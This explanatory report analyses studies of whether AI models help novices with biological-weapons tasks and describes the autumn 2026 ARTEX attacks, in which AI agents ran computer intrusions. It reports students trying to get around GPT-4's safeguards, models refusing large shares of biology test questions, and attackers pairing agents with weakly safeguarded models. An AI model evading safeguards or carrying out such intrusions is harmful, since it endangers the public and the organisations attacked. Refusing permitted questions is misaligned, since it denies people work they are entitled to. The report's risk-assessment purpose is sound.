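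Slightly fewer novices with AI than without it completed the core tasks, so the estimate of 1.4 does not mean that AI made them 1.4 times as likely to do so. For the core tasks together, the model gives a ratio of 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. The unmodelled ratio is 0.79, with a much wider interval, from 0.24 to 2.62. The interval for the 1.4 estimate also ends at 2.62, but this is a coincidence.

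Participants who succeeded at one task tended to succeed at others. If success on the three core tasks were independent, multiplying the internet group's success rates would give the share expected to complete all three, about 1.2%. The actual share was more than five times as high. This is partly because participants had to succeed at cell culture before they could attempt virus production, but some participants were also better at this work. On cell culture, scoring one standard deviation higher on a reasoning test was associated with about 1.9 times the odds of success, similar to the roughly 1.8 times associated with access to AI.

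### Why the null result is weak evidence

A trial's power is its chance of detecting a real effect. Active Site planned for 90% power, assuming that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group would complete the core tasks. The actual rates were so low that the trial lost most of this power. Hong and colleagues calculate that the trial would have had only a 36% chance of detecting an effect if AI had doubled the odds of completion, and a 73% chance if AI had tripled them. With about 76 people per group, a 6.6% success rate without AI and the statistical test they used, the trial reaches 80% power only if AI raises the success rate to roughly 22%. Detecting a doubling with 80% power would take at least 250 people per group.

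The result is still evidence, and we can use likelihood ratios to measure how strong it is. Nine people completed the core tasks, four of them from the AI group. If AI made no difference, each of the nine had about a one-in-two chance of coming from that group, and if AI doubled the chance of finishing, each had a two-in-three chance.

| True effect of AI on finishing | Chance that exactly four of nine finishers had AI | Likelihood ratio in favour of no effect |
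|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 1 |
| 1.4 times as likely | 18% | 1.3 |
| Twice as likely | 10% | 2.4 |
| Three times as likely | 4% | 6.3 |

The trial is therefore decent evidence against a tripling, slight evidence against a doubling and almost no evidence against a 1.4-fold increase. This makes Amodei's estimate of a doubling or tripling by mid-2025 look somewhat less likely, especially because Claude Opus 4 was one of the models in the trial. But Anthropic's tests covered other tasks, and Amodei did not say that complete beginners would benefit this much.

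Using the trial to support the bottleneck explanation has two problems. The trial had low power, and the not-yet explanation also predicts failure with early models. Even a precise estimate of zero from a trial with thousands of people would have been about equally likely under both explanations if the trial used only mid-2025 models.

The trial weakens the safeguard explanation more, at least for 2025. If refusals and filters were the main obstacle for novices, those who worked without classifiers should have done much better than the internet group. Instead, 73 of 77 failed to complete the core tasks. The 95% interval for their success rate is about 2% to 13%, so we can be fairly confident that most beginners in this position would fail with these models, with or without a filter. The trial does not show whether filters were stopping people with some laboratory training, or whether filters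 have become more important with the models of 2026.

### What forecasters expected

Before the results came out, biology experts and superforecasters (people with a strong record in forecasting contests) predicted that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group would complete the core tasks. The actual completion rates were about half the predicted rate for the internet group and about a fifth for the AI group.

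The forecasters may have been less wrong about AI's contribution than these figures suggest. They expected AI to multiply success by 2.25, which is within the trial's interval of 0.24 to 2.62. They certainly underestimated how hard the work is for beginners, but it is much less certain that they overestimated how much AI helps.

In a post on the site of METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, one of the trial's organisers reports that the result surprised most of the forecasters and that several people lowered their estimates of current risk somewhat. A small reduction seems right, because the risk depends on the share of people who can do the work with AI, and that share turned out to be much smaller than the forecasters thought, whatever the reason.

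He also thinks such trials are too slow for the industry they are meant to inform. This one took four people more than a year, and four new frontier models came out while it was running. He wants a large trial every six months, alongside quicker written tests of each new model. The trial cost $1.9 million, which is comparable to the cost of building some written tests, and he considers skilled staff harder to find than money. He also warns that the trial covers only one kind of threat, the novice who wants to do laboratory work, and that it may understate what AI can do for someone who has learned to use it well. Because filters take months to develop, he wants companies to have them ready before a trial shows they are needed.

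### Where the cloning went wrong

In November 2026, researchers from SecureBio and the RAND Corporation published a reanalysis of the trial, *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak, Admans et al., 2026). They reconstructed what participants had done and when, and read the participants' conversations with the chatbots. They concentrated on molecular cloning, the only task at which the AI group did worse.

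Cloning begins with a planning step that requires no manual skill. Participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA from a bank of 17 and pick a suitable method for joining them. A chatbot with enough context should be good at this. In the original analysis, 60 people in the AI group had requested materials and 56 of them had requested the right ones, but only 12 went on to make the correct DNA. It looked as though people knew what to do but failed when they tried to do it.

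That impression came from how the original analysis scored the requests. Many participants had asked for several pieces of DNA, and it marked them correct if the right pieces were among those they requested. Rodriguez and colleagues instead checked the laboratory notebooks to see which pieces each person had used in their final attempt.

| Stage of the cloning task (AI group) | Original scoring | Rescored from notebooks |
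|---|---|---|
| Requested any materials | 60 | 60 |
| Had the right pieces of DNA | 56 | 33 |
| Also used a workable method | not scored | 29 |
| Made the correct DNA | 12 | 12 |
| Success among those with a sound plan | 21% | 41% |

So 31 of the 60 began their last attempt with a plan that could not have succeeded. Rodriguez and colleagues found from the transcripts that the models had frequently given incorrect advice. Hong and colleagues had noticed the same problem on a smaller scale. Chatbots often produced wrong DNA sequences and recommended wrong materials. The AI group sent in its first requests sooner than the internet group but was no quicker to get them right.

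Rodriguez and colleagues then compared models from mid-2025 with models from 2026 on the same choice. The newer models no longer made several of the consequential mistakes. They also handled badly written questions much better, which matters because beginners often don't know what to ask. The researchers conclude, in a passage quoted in *November 2026 links* (Turner, 2026), that the trial's models gave less help than a current text-based model could have.

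This favours the not-yet explanation over a purely physical bottleneck. Many participants arrived at the bench with bad plans, and newer models gave better ones, as we would expect if the models were the problem. If manual skill were the only obstacle, most participants should have arrived with sound plans and failed at the bench. The results by task also fit the not-yet explanation. The AI group's clearest gain was in cell culture, which depends on clean technique and a trained eye, and it gained nothing in cloning, which depends heavily on a puzzle that a computer can solve. If the bottleneck were physical, AI should have helped most with desk work and least with manual work.

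### What better advice would change

As a rough calculation, suppose all 60 people who requested materials had started with a sound plan and 41% of them had succeeded. About 25 would have made the correct DNA instead of 12, doubling the AI group's success rate at cloning from 16% to 32%. If completion of all three core tasks had risen in proportion, about eight people (11% of the group) would have finished instead of four. In a trial of this size, the difference between the groups would probably still not have been significant.

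Even 41% may be too high an estimate, because people who found the right plan despite poor advice were probably more careful or more able than the rest, and so more likely to succeed in the lab. Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can know how the others would have done with the right materials, and they present 41% as an upper limit on the success rate.

The other 59% had a workable plan and still failed, so the manual work was also an obstacle, though a smaller one than the original scoring implied. People might overcome it with more practice or better advice about what had gone wrong. We can't know from the reanalysis whether they would, because the researchers tested the newer models' answers but nobody tried following them in a laboratory.

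Models may have improved more at choosing pieces of DNA than at helping a novice whose cells are dying for no obvious reason. The choice of DNA has a definite right answer that a model can work out from the sequences, whereas the novice has to notice the relevant signs and describe them before any model can help. None of this covers the parts of a real attack that the trial left out, such as obtaining materials or releasing a pathogen.

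### The dispute over tacit knowledge

People who emphasise the physical obstacle usually cite tacit knowledge. SecureBio's scientists think this term lumps together skills that differ enormously in difficulty. *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock, Mak, Götting and three colleagues, 2026) ranks these skills by how long they take to learn. Someone can pick up basic manual techniques in days with a supervisor, or in weeks alone. Learning to follow a whole procedure correctly and recognise common failures takes weeks to months. Learning to adapt a procedure to new conditions, or to work out why an experiment has failed in an undocumented way, can take years.

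They argue that only the hardest skills keep novices out, and that the simplest routes to harm do not require them. They point out that American universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in the biological and biomedical sciences in 2022, and that some 7,500 students a year, many of them young, take part in the iGEM biological engineering competition. According to excerpts in Turner (2026), *October 2026 links*, they estimate that people can learn many of the other virus-production skills in days and become competent within weeks. They do not claim that anyone with basic skills could immediately make a weapon.

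The trial partly supports them. In the internet group, which had no AI, 55% succeeded at cell culture in eight weeks. Hong and colleagues had expected far fewer, because biologists traditionally learn the technique from a mentor. About four in five people learned to measure liquids accurately, but those who did typically needed eight attempts in the internet group and five in the AI group.

The results for virus production fit their estimate less well. Only 12% of the internet group and 18% of the AI group produced virus, despite spending most of the summer in the laboratory. Those figures may understate what beginners can learn, since participants first had to succeed at cell culture and divided their time among several tasks. Still, without a teacher, only a minority of participants became "competent within weeks" at this task.

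Jia and colleagues also say that novices' past attempts at bioweapons did not fail for lack of laboratory skill, but there have been too few attempts to conclude much from them.

Participants in both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single chatbot. This partly supports the traditional view, since people apparently learned technique better by watching someone than by reading. But it also weakens that view, because a skill that people can learn from free videos and a few weeks of practice is not much of a barrier, with or without AI. If the bottleneck explanation is right, the obstacle is more likely to be diagnosing unfamiliar failures, or something outside the laboratory.

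### Why written tests look so different

The forecasters had good reason for their optimism. The Virology Capabilities Test is a set of questions, some with images, about problems virologists run into in the laboratory. According to METR, OpenAI's o3 outscored 94% of expert virologists on questions in their own specialties. Participants in the trial's AI group could use o3 every day, but 95% of them failed to complete the core tasks.

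Hong and colleagues suggest that the tests measure chatbot abilities that beginners can't easily use. Experts write the questions and include the right technical terms and relevant details. A beginner may not know which details matter, and may not recognise a wrong answer. Many participants also made limited use of the chatbots, and two in five never uploaded a photograph of their work for one to examine. This may not have hurt their results much, because participants who uploaded more images or used the chatbots more did no better at cell culture.

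Between the second week and the last, participants in the AI group became less convinced that chatbots were helping them, while those in the internet group became more convinced that chatbots would have helped.

Tests of written laboratory procedures have the same weakness. Active Site chose its models partly for their high scores on three such tests, which covered protocols, virology and cloning. Yet cloning was the task on which the AI group did worst relative to the internet group. AI has often produced much larger gains in studies where people only answer questions or write plans.

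Scores have continued to rise. In a more recent evaluation, SecureBio found that an unreleased model did better on the Virology Capabilities Test than any other model it had tried. Some other comparisons are difficult because models now refuse so many questions. Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5.4 refused between 35% and 90% of the questions on two related biology tests. Scores are also less informative now that they are high. Low scores helped rule out danger, since a model that knew less than a virologist could hardly replace one, but o3 had already beaten most of the experts and its users still failed.

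### Trials with newer models and other people

Nobody seems to have published a comparable laboratory trial with 2026 models, or one with experienced biologists. The earlier wet-lab studies were small or short. In a pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory, ten employees with no wet-lab experience worked through a procedure with bacteria, some with an AI reasoning model and others with only the internet. If each group had five people, the AI group would have needed four more successes than the other group for the difference to be statistically significant. A study that small can help researchers plan a larger one, but it can't settle whether AI helps.

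The gap matters more as models improve. Their performance in some areas has been doubling every eight months, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, and Active Site's participants began work almost a year and a half ago. METR's post gives a rise of 15 percentage points as an example of a result that would change the assessment of risk, which is about the smallest effect that a repeat trial of the same size could reliably detect.

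If a repeat with 2026 models found that 25% of the AI group completed the core tasks while the internet group stayed near 7%, that would be strong evidence against the idea that novices can't get past the laboratory stage. If the AI group stayed at 5% despite much better advice, the not-yet explanation would become less plausible, though its supporters could still argue that the next generation of models might succeed. Adding a third group that follows a correct plan written by an expert would make either result easier to interpret, because its failures would show how much of the difficulty remains when the advice is right.

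The organiser who wrote METR's post expects trials with experienced biologists to be much harder to run, because experts are difficult to recruit and success is hard to define when they are working on something new. Experts already have most of the manual skills that novices lack, so a bottleneck in lab work would hold them back much less, and even modest help from AI might matter more.

AI might also help people avoid the manual work instead of teaching them to do it. Rodriguez and colleagues write that if tacit knowledge is an insurmountable barrier, the biosecurity field should focus more on insiders and on AI agents that misuse contract research companies or "cloud labs", automated laboratories that run experiments for remote customers.

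OpenAI has begun to test something close to this. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) quotes the company's account of an exercise in which GPT-6.2 Astra had to run weeks of work in a simulated, well-equipped laboratory. The model had to modify three harmless organisms, operate the instruments and recover from its own mistakes, with no human guidance once it had started. A simulation leaves out much of what goes wrong with real cells and equipment, and OpenAI has not yet decided what level of success would be concerning.

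## Uplift in planning and knowledge studies, 2024 to 2026

In most published studies of uplift, people answered questions or drafted plans instead of working in a laboratory. Two such studies in January 2024 found no significant help from AI, while two in 2026 found large and significant effects. These studies used different tasks, people and scales, so their results don't establish a steady rise. In the one series of trials that kept its task fixed, uplift grew much less than it appears to from the headline numbers.

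### Two null results in 2024

In RAND's *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024) had fifteen teams of three each plan a biological attack. Each team had up to 80 hours and used either the internet alone or the internet and one of two chatbots. Judges rated the plans' viability on a nine-point scale. According to AI CERTs, plans written with a chatbot scored on average 0.22 points lower than those written without one. Each condition had only a handful of plans, so one unusually able team could have moved the average by more than that.

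RAND concluded that the models of the time did not measurably change the risk of an attack, but Mouton did not extend this conclusion to later models. DailyAI reported that no team had produced a workable plan and quoted him as saying that future models might close the knowledge gap that existing ones had left open.

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) appeared six days later. Its 100 participants worked alone on five tasks, one for each stage of an attack from the first idea to release, and most tasks took 20 to 30 minutes. Access to GPT-4 raised the average accuracy score, on a ten-point scale, by 0.88 points for experts and 0.25 for students. Neither gain was statistically significant after a correction for testing many outcomes, though OpenAI notes that the gain in total accuracy would have been significant if it had been the only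 outcome tested. The study was also too small to detect anything but a very large effect, so it is weak evidence that GPT-4 gave no help.

The experts gained three and a half times as much as the students, but these data don't show how much of the gap came from expertise and how much from refusals. The experts used a research version of GPT-4 that did not refuse dangerous questions, while the students used the public version. About 10% of the students' conversations included a refusal or a technical error, compared with 1% of the experts', and some students spent a lot of time trying to get around the safeguards.

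Walsh (2024), in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, warned against treating either study as conclusive. OpenAI's researchers found that detailed instructions and troubleshooting tips were already available through a quick search, without GPT-4. They took the rarity of bioterrorism as a sign that the bottleneck was something other than information, such as laboratory access or expertise. A lack of people who want to carry out such attacks would explain the rarity equally well.

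### Trials with newer models

In a longer trial in 2025, Anthropic gave groups of 8 to 10 people up to two days to draft a complete plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Some had only basic internet resources, while others also had a version of Claude without safeguards. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025). Anthropic's *System card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 lists these trials among the tests after which the company could no longer rule out that the model would seriously help attackers. As of July 2025 the institute listed no such trial for the six other developers it examined, although OpenAI had run its own study eighteen months earlier.

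The largest published effect comes from Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*. They gave 57 novices questions and computer tasks from eight benchmarks (standard sets of test problems). Ten people without a scientific background answered the written questions over two months, alternating between working with and without AI. The other 47 could program and typically did one longer task each, with or without AI. Participants had up to 13 hours for the hardest tasks. Those with AI could use several public models, including o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, with the usual safeguards on.

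Zhang and colleagues found that novices' accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17% with AI, which is roughly 3.4 times as high. They report that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87), but that figure is a ratio of odds, where the odds are the chance of a correct answer divided by the chance of a wrong one.

Anthropic's most informative trial, described in its April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, gave people with biology doctorates 16 hours to write a full laboratory protocol for recovering a difficult virus from synthetic DNA. The group with Mythos Preview averaged 64% of the 96 available points, and the group with only the internet averaged 37%. Anthropic calls the improvement significant.

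| Date | Study | Participants | Model | Safeguards | Measure | Effect of AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jan 2024 | Mouton and colleagues | 15 teams of three | Two chatbots | On | Viability of an attack plan, nine-point scale | −0.22 points, not significant |
| Jan 2024 | OpenAI | 50 experts | GPT-4 | Off | Accuracy on five tasks, ten-point scale | +0.88 points, not significant |
| Jan 2024 | OpenAI | 50 students | GPT-4 | On | Same | +0.25 points, not significant |
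| May 2025 | Anthropic | Groups of 8 to 10 | Claude Opus 4 | Off | Graded acquisition plan | Contributed to stricter safeguards |
| Feb 2026 | Zhang and colleagues | 57 novices | Several, mostly from 2025 | On | Accuracy on eight benchmarks | Odds ratio 4.16 (2.63 to 6.87) |
| Apr 2026 | Anthropic | 18 doctoral biologists | Claude Mythos Preview | Off | Score on a virus protocol | 0.64 against 0.37, significant |
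| June 2026 | Anthropic | 10 doctoral chemists | Claude Mythos 5 | Off | Graded chemical attack plan | "Significant uplift" |

The chemistry trial had seven people with the model and three without, so its result depends heavily on who those three were.

### One result, several effect sizes

The Mythos Preview result is an improvement from about 36 marks out of 96 to about 61, which can be reported as a 1.7-fold increase or as a difference of 0.27 of the total marks. The choice of measure can determine whether one study's effect looks larger or smaller than another's.

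| Comparison | Without AI | With AI | Difference | Ratio | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, all tasks | 5% | 17% | 12 points | 3.4 | 4.2 |
| Zhang and colleagues, virology troubleshooting | 5.1% | 27.7% | 23 points | 5.4 | 7.1 |
| Zhang and colleagues, human pathogens | 10.4% | 41.3% | 31 points | 4.0 | 6.1 |
| Mythos Preview, virus protocol | 37% | 64% | 27 points | 1.7 | 3.0 |

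Zhang and colleagues' overall effect is twice the size of Anthropic's when measured as a ratio, but less than half the size when measured as a difference. Within their study, virology shows the bigger effect by ratio and human pathogens by difference. Ratios depend strongly on how badly people do without AI. A group that starts at 5% can improve twentyfold before it reaches a perfect score, whereas one that starts at 37% can improve only 2.7-fold.

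The results would not be comparable even on the same scale, because they measure different things. OpenAI's 0.88 points is about 9% of a ten-point scale, but comparing it with Anthropic's 27% does not show that AI's help to experts tripled in two years. OpenAI's scoring gave no credit for advanced steps if the participant had missed an earlier one they depended on, so a single early mistake could lose a participant many points. Its participants also spent half an hour on each of several unrelated tasks, while Anthropic's spent up to 16 hours on one protocol. Zhang and colleagues' 17% is mostly a share of questions that people got entirely right, rather than a mark of this kind, and many of the questions required picking every true statement from a list.

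Researchers sometimes handle this by dividing each effect by the spread of scores among participants. That makes the units match, but a group of similar people has a narrow spread, so the same gain looks bigger among ten virologists than among ten people picked at random.

### Are the effects growing?

The best evidence on growth comes from the virus protocol, because Anthropic has used it with three models. Besides the 96 marks, the marking scheme has 18 critical points, and a mistake at any of them would make the procedure fail. The last column below is a rough illustration that assumes mistakes at the 18 points are independent and equally likely.

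| Model | People with the model | Average critical failures | Implied chance of a protocol with none |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 10 | 5.6 | 0.12% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 | 6.6 | 0.03% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 12 | 4.3 | 0.7% |

Mythos Preview clearly did best, but Opus 4.6 did worse than Opus 4.5. Anthropic points out that the Opus 4.5 group could spread its 16 hours over four days instead of three, which may have helped. The samples are also small enough that chance could have changed the ranking of two models of similar ability.

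The last column shows how much the choice of measure matters. Between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, critical failures fell by about a third, while the implied chance of a flawless protocol rose 27-fold. Someone could honestly report either number as the rate of progress. The chance is still below 1%, and the true figure is probably lower, because if nearly everyone makes the same mistake, very few people will write a flawless protocol. In the trial, nobody wrote a complete protocol, and the best attempt had two critical failures. Anthropic had decided to treat an average below 1.8 critical failures as notable. On the same assumptions, an average of 1.8 would give a 15% chance of a flawless protocol.

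Uplift has not grown as clearly as scores have. Participants using Opus 4.5 scored 1.97 times as high as their control group, and those using Mythos Preview scored 1.7 times as high as theirs. Uplift fell by this measure, probably because the two control groups were different. *Section 2*, a published summary of the Mythos Preview card, gives 0.27 as the lowest average score, which belonged to a control group. If that was the control group for Opus 4.5, participants using Opus 4.5 scored about 0.53, a gain of 0.26. The gain with Mythos Preview was 0.27. On that assumption, the gain hardly changed because scores rose by about 0.11 with AI and 0.10 without it.

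Chance could easily explain the change in the controls, since the two groups had 11 and 6 people. If individual scores typically varied by 0.2 around the average, two groups of that size would be expected to differ by about 0.1 by chance. Under the same assumption, the 0.27 gain with Mythos Preview has a 95% interval of roughly 0.06 to 0.48. This is good evidence that the model helped, but uplift could have doubled or halved since Opus 4.5.

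### The newest system cards

Anthropic's later cards contain more human testing but fewer comparisons with people who lacked AI. For Mythos 5, released in June 2026, Anthropic had five teams of three devise catastrophic biological scenarios, and every team had the model. The human tests in the September card for Mythos 5.1 were expert ratings and team exercises, again without an internet-only group. Biology experts gave Mythos 5.1 a median rating of 2 out of 4 for uplift, the same as Mythos Preview received in April. Those who had tried both Mythos 5 and 5.1 rated 5.1 the same or lower.

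The current model, Claude Mythos 5.2, came out on November 9. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the public version, Fable 5.2, as the same model with strong biology and cybersecurity safeguards. According to the system card, quoted in Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), expert graders judged that people without the model would have needed 15 working days to reproduce what the teams did with it in 16 hours. The estimate for the earlier Opus 5.5 was 8.4 days. In two scenarios, 27 of 32 participants said they could not have finished in 16 hours without the model.

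This looks like a near-doubling, but the same kind of estimate for Mythos 5 averaged 72.5 working days in June, about five times the November figure. The drop does not mean the model became less useful, because the tasks differed. The June teams had worked on protecting a crop from an engineered disease, while the November scenarios concerned rare-earth metals and viruses that infect bacteria. Such estimates also rise when a team submits more ambitious work, whether or not the work would succeed. No report in the November exercise scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

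Nobody seems to have published a comparison of people working with and without the current GPT or Gemini models. The simulated laboratory work in OpenAI's card for GPT-6.2 Astra tested the model on its own. OpenAI found "at most a mild uplift" in 2024, but its public assessment has changed a great deal since then. Fortune (2025) reported that in June 2025 OpenAI expected some successors to o3 to reach its high-risk level for biology. OpenAI later placed ChatGPT Agent at that level, which according to NTI's *Risky Business* meant it believed the system might meaningfully help novices. A company can make that decision as a precaution, so it is weak evidence of the size of any effect.

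Anthropic wrote in its September card that it may skip uplift trials for models that do not advance the frontier, because the results are unlikely to change its risk assessment. This is reasonable for a company that already treats its models as dangerous and guards them accordingly. But skipping trials would leave gaps in the series of results that outsiders need to measure a trend.

### People, refusals and the control group's internet

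Results also depend on how well participants use the model. On most benchmarks with available data, the best model alone beat Zhang and colleagues' novices with AI. In the molecular biology test, models alone scored 49% and novices with AI scored 25%. Mythos Preview averaged 4.0 critical failures alone and 4.3 with a biologist in charge, so Anthropic's doctoral biologists added nothing measurable either. If people learn to trust and question models better between studies, measured uplift will rise even if the models stay the same.

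Zhang and colleagues found that 89.6% of participants with AI gave no sign of difficulty getting past safeguards, and they conclude that safeguards hardly hinder such use. Their data don't support so strong a conclusion. The participants were answering benchmark questions, many of which a legitimate biologist might ask, and only 11% of participants used Claude Opus 4, the one model Anthropic had released with its bioweapons classifier. The finding is good evidence that ordinary refusals in 2025 did not keep novices from a lot of relevant knowledge, but weak evidence about how well filters block explicit weapons requests.

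Score ceilings can hide progress, and longer answers can earn more marks by including more detail. On one automated virology task, Anthropic's models have scored between 0.91 and 0.94 since Opus 4.6, leaving little room to improve. On another, Mythos 5 scored 0.77, slightly below Mythos Preview's 0.81. Anthropic attributes this to shorter answers that left out small steps the marking scheme rewards. OpenAI suspected that GPT-4 users seemed more thorough partly because models write everything down, whereas people often don't record every detail they find.

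The most awkward problem may be keeping AI out of the control group. OpenAI told its control group that using any generative AI, including AI built into search engines, would disqualify them. Zhang and colleagues had theirs switch off AI summaries in search results. But people who avoid chatbots in 2026 can still read web pages that chatbots wrote. If those pages are helpful, control scores will gradually rise and uplift will appear to shrink, even though AI is helping both groups.

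Uplift also has two reasonable baselines. Anthropic measures it against the tools of 2023, which shows how much AI has changed what people can do. In an August 2026 post about Fable 5, however, Anthropic describes significant uplift as capabilities an attacker "could not find anywhere else". That would mean comparing Fable 5 with rival models, including open-weight ones. A new model could offer large uplift over the tools of 2023 but almost none over a free model released a month earlier, in which case safeguards on the new model would prevent little misuse.

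### What a rising trend would mean

The bottleneck and not-yet explanations both predict that uplift in planning and knowledge should grow, so even a perfectly measured rise would barely help us choose between them. The safeguard explanation depends more on the size of uplift without safeguards than on its trend, and the low-demand explanation makes no prediction about uplift.

A rise would count against the simpler claim that AI adds nothing to knowledge and planning. That claim was defensible after the RAND study, but Zhang and colleagues' result is already strong evidence against it, even without a trend, because the lower end of their interval is an odds ratio of 2.63.

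Comparing their study with the 2025 laboratory trial is more useful than looking for a trend. Both gave novices models of roughly the same generation. On written questions, the novices' accuracy more than tripled, and they beat the expert average on three of four benchmarks, although the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question. In the laboratory, AI made no detectable difference to how many novices finished the core tasks. These results fit the bottleneck explanation, which predicts a large effect on written questions and a small or absent one in the laboratory.

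But AI has not solved the planning problem either. Zhang and colleagues found no uplift on only one benchmark, a long virology design task on which novices scored 53% with AI and 58% without. Everyone had received the key scientific paper, and the researchers suspect that finding it was most of what AI could have helped with. An omission in the instructions and some refusals make the result less reliable. In Anthropic's tests of Mythos Preview, no participant with a doctorate but no weapons expertise produced a catastrophic scenario free of critical flaws, while experts consistently produced largely feasible ones. Non-experts therefore still lack some of the necessary knowledge, as the not-yet explanation holds. Anthropic adds that a significant gap would remain between writing a perfect protocol and carrying it out, because the work is difficult even for experts.

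A plateau in uplift would be more informative than continued growth. If people using models several generations from now still made mistakes that would ruin their plans, the not-yet explanation would look much weaker. The bottleneck explanation would be unaffected, because it doesn't depend on planning being hard.

### Measuring the trend properly

A proper measurement would repeat one trial with each major new model, using the same secret tasks, marking scheme and time limit, and new people from the same pool. Most importantly, each trial would include a group that uses the same old model. Comparing the new model with the old one in the same month, among the same kind of people, removes most of the effects of a changing internet and growing familiarity with AI. The old model should be open-weight, so that no company can retire or alter it between trials.

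This design also needs fewer people. Suppose scores have a standard deviation of 0.2 and the researchers want an 80% chance of detecting an improvement of 0.1. Comparing a new model directly with an old one takes about 63 people per group, or 126 in all. Comparing the uplift from two separate trials, each with its own control group, takes about 125 people in each of four groups, or 500 in all, because the random errors of all four groups add up. Anthropic's groups had between 6 and 12 people.

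Two more groups would be worth the expense. One would use the new model with its safeguards on, and how far its scores fell below those of the group without safeguards would measure the safeguards' effect. The other would use only a saved copy of the web from 2023, which would keep Anthropic's chosen baseline fixed. Graders should not know which participants used AI. Zhang and colleagues found that answers written with AI were longer and had more numbered steps, so someone would have to put every answer into a standard format before grading.

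OpenAI kept its own study small partly because every repetition teaches more people about biological threats. Using a harmless virus would reduce that problem and let trained technicians test a sample of the written protocols in a laboratory. They could then count how many protocols work, which we cannot learn from a score of 0.64.

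## The ARTEX cyberattacks of autumn 2026

In autumn 2026, attackers used AI agents against banks, government ministries and technology companies in many countries. These were real attacks, unlike the tasks that researchers set for volunteers in uplift studies. The attackers often used ARTEX, a free agentic attack framework (software that directs AI models through the stages of a computer intrusion with little human input). ARTEX has no model of its own, and users can connect it to almost any model.

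Attackers could therefore use the same tool with models that had strong or weak safeguards. Most chose models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which have weak safeguards and cost very little. This supports the view that safeguards affect what attackers do, but it doesn't explain why attacks rose when they did, because capable open-weight models had been available for well over a year.

### From a free tool to an FBI alert

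ARTEX was supposed to be a tool for penetration testing, in which an organisation lets someone attack its systems to find the weak points. Its developer, reportedly a Chinese cybersecurity engineer, posted it on the code-sharing site GitHub. *Agentic attackers are ramping up without frontier models* (Vehent, 2026) dates the release to July, while *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’* (Greig, 2026) dates it to August.

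Attackers were using ARTEX by September. Seven South Korean financial institutions disclosed breaches between late September and early October. *Unknown Threat Actor Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Target South Korean Finance* (2026), published on October 7 by the American security company CrowdStrike, describes servers behind a campaign that had taken data from South Korean financial institutions. CrowdStrike recognised the tool from ARTEX settings and session records that the attackers had left on those servers.

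On October 8 the developer denied responsibility for any crimes and said ARTEX would get no more public updates. The developer later took it down, but by then other people had copies. For *‘The Code Is Already Copied Everywhere’* (2026), Cox spoke in late November to several people who were still offering ARTEX to anyone who wanted it. The security company ThreatBook discontinued a similar framework, CyberStrikeAI, after attackers abused it, but independent copies remain online, according to The Hacker News' *ThreatBook Kills Open-Source Version of CyberStrikeAI* (2026). Developers can't take back published code or model weights once other people have copied them.

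The next major case became public in mid-October. Attackers had taken over credentials belonging to a backup service run by ConnectWise, an IT management company. Customers had given the service access to their Microsoft 365 accounts, so the attackers could use it to try to enter those accounts. On October 21 Microsoft attributed the attack to Storm-0940, its name for a group aligned with the Chinese state, in *AI-driven, large-scale nation-state campaign using ARTEX enables supply chain compromise* (2026). In several attacks the group went from choosing a target to holding privileged access in under three hours.

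CrowdStrike's *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (2026) appeared eight days later. Vapor Panda is CrowdStrike's name for another group linked to China. Starting on October 17, nine days after the developer's announcement, the group used ARTEX against more than 200 organisations in 11 days. The targets included foreign ministries on several continents, American defence and semiconductor companies, and telephone companies.

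The FBI issued its alert on November 13. By the end of the month, the American cybersecurity agency CISA had responded to "numerous incidents" involving ARTEX and similar frameworks in federal agencies, state and local governments and critical infrastructure, according to its *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026).

### Organisations targeted and organisations breached

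Microsoft said that the group Storm-0940 had targeted 2,250 Microsoft 365 customers and that most of its targeting failed. Windows Forum's *Storm-0940 Used ConnectWise Apps to Target 2,250 Microsoft 365 Tenants, Microsoft Says* (2026) points out that this is narrower than the claim in some headlines that an AI agent had hacked 2,250 organisations through ConnectWise.

| Campaign | Targeted | Confirmed breached |
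|---|---|---|
| South Korean finance, September to October | Unclear | Seven institutions disclosed breaches |
| Storm-0940, from September | Hundreds of organisations, and more than 2,250 Microsoft 365 customers through ConnectWise | "Many", with no figure |
| Vapor Panda, from October 17 | More than 200 organisations | Nine |

The nine are the organisations where CrowdStrike confirmed that the attackers were active after getting in. The group also tried passwords or searched for credentials at 12 or more others, according to The Hacker News' *Chinese Hackers Use AI-Powered ARTEX to Target Over 200 Organizations Worldwide* (2026). Nine is probably an undercount, since a security company sees only part of what an attacker does. But CrowdStrike's report cites no confirmation from a victim or a government, according to Bot Mutiny's *CrowdStrike Says China-Linked Group Used ARTEX AI Agents and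 DeepSeek* (2026).

Nine breaches out of 200 targets is a success rate of about 4%, which amounts to one breach every 29 hours. ARTEX seems to have helped mainly by raising the number of targets rather than the success rate. CrowdStrike similarly says that such tools let a small team pursue more targets than it could by hand. In a more extreme example, Storm-0940 made 2,900 sign-in attempts a minute, enough to try all 2,250 customers once in under 50 seconds, according to *Microsoft pins ConnectWise supply-chain attack to China-state aligned threat group* (Kapko, 2026).

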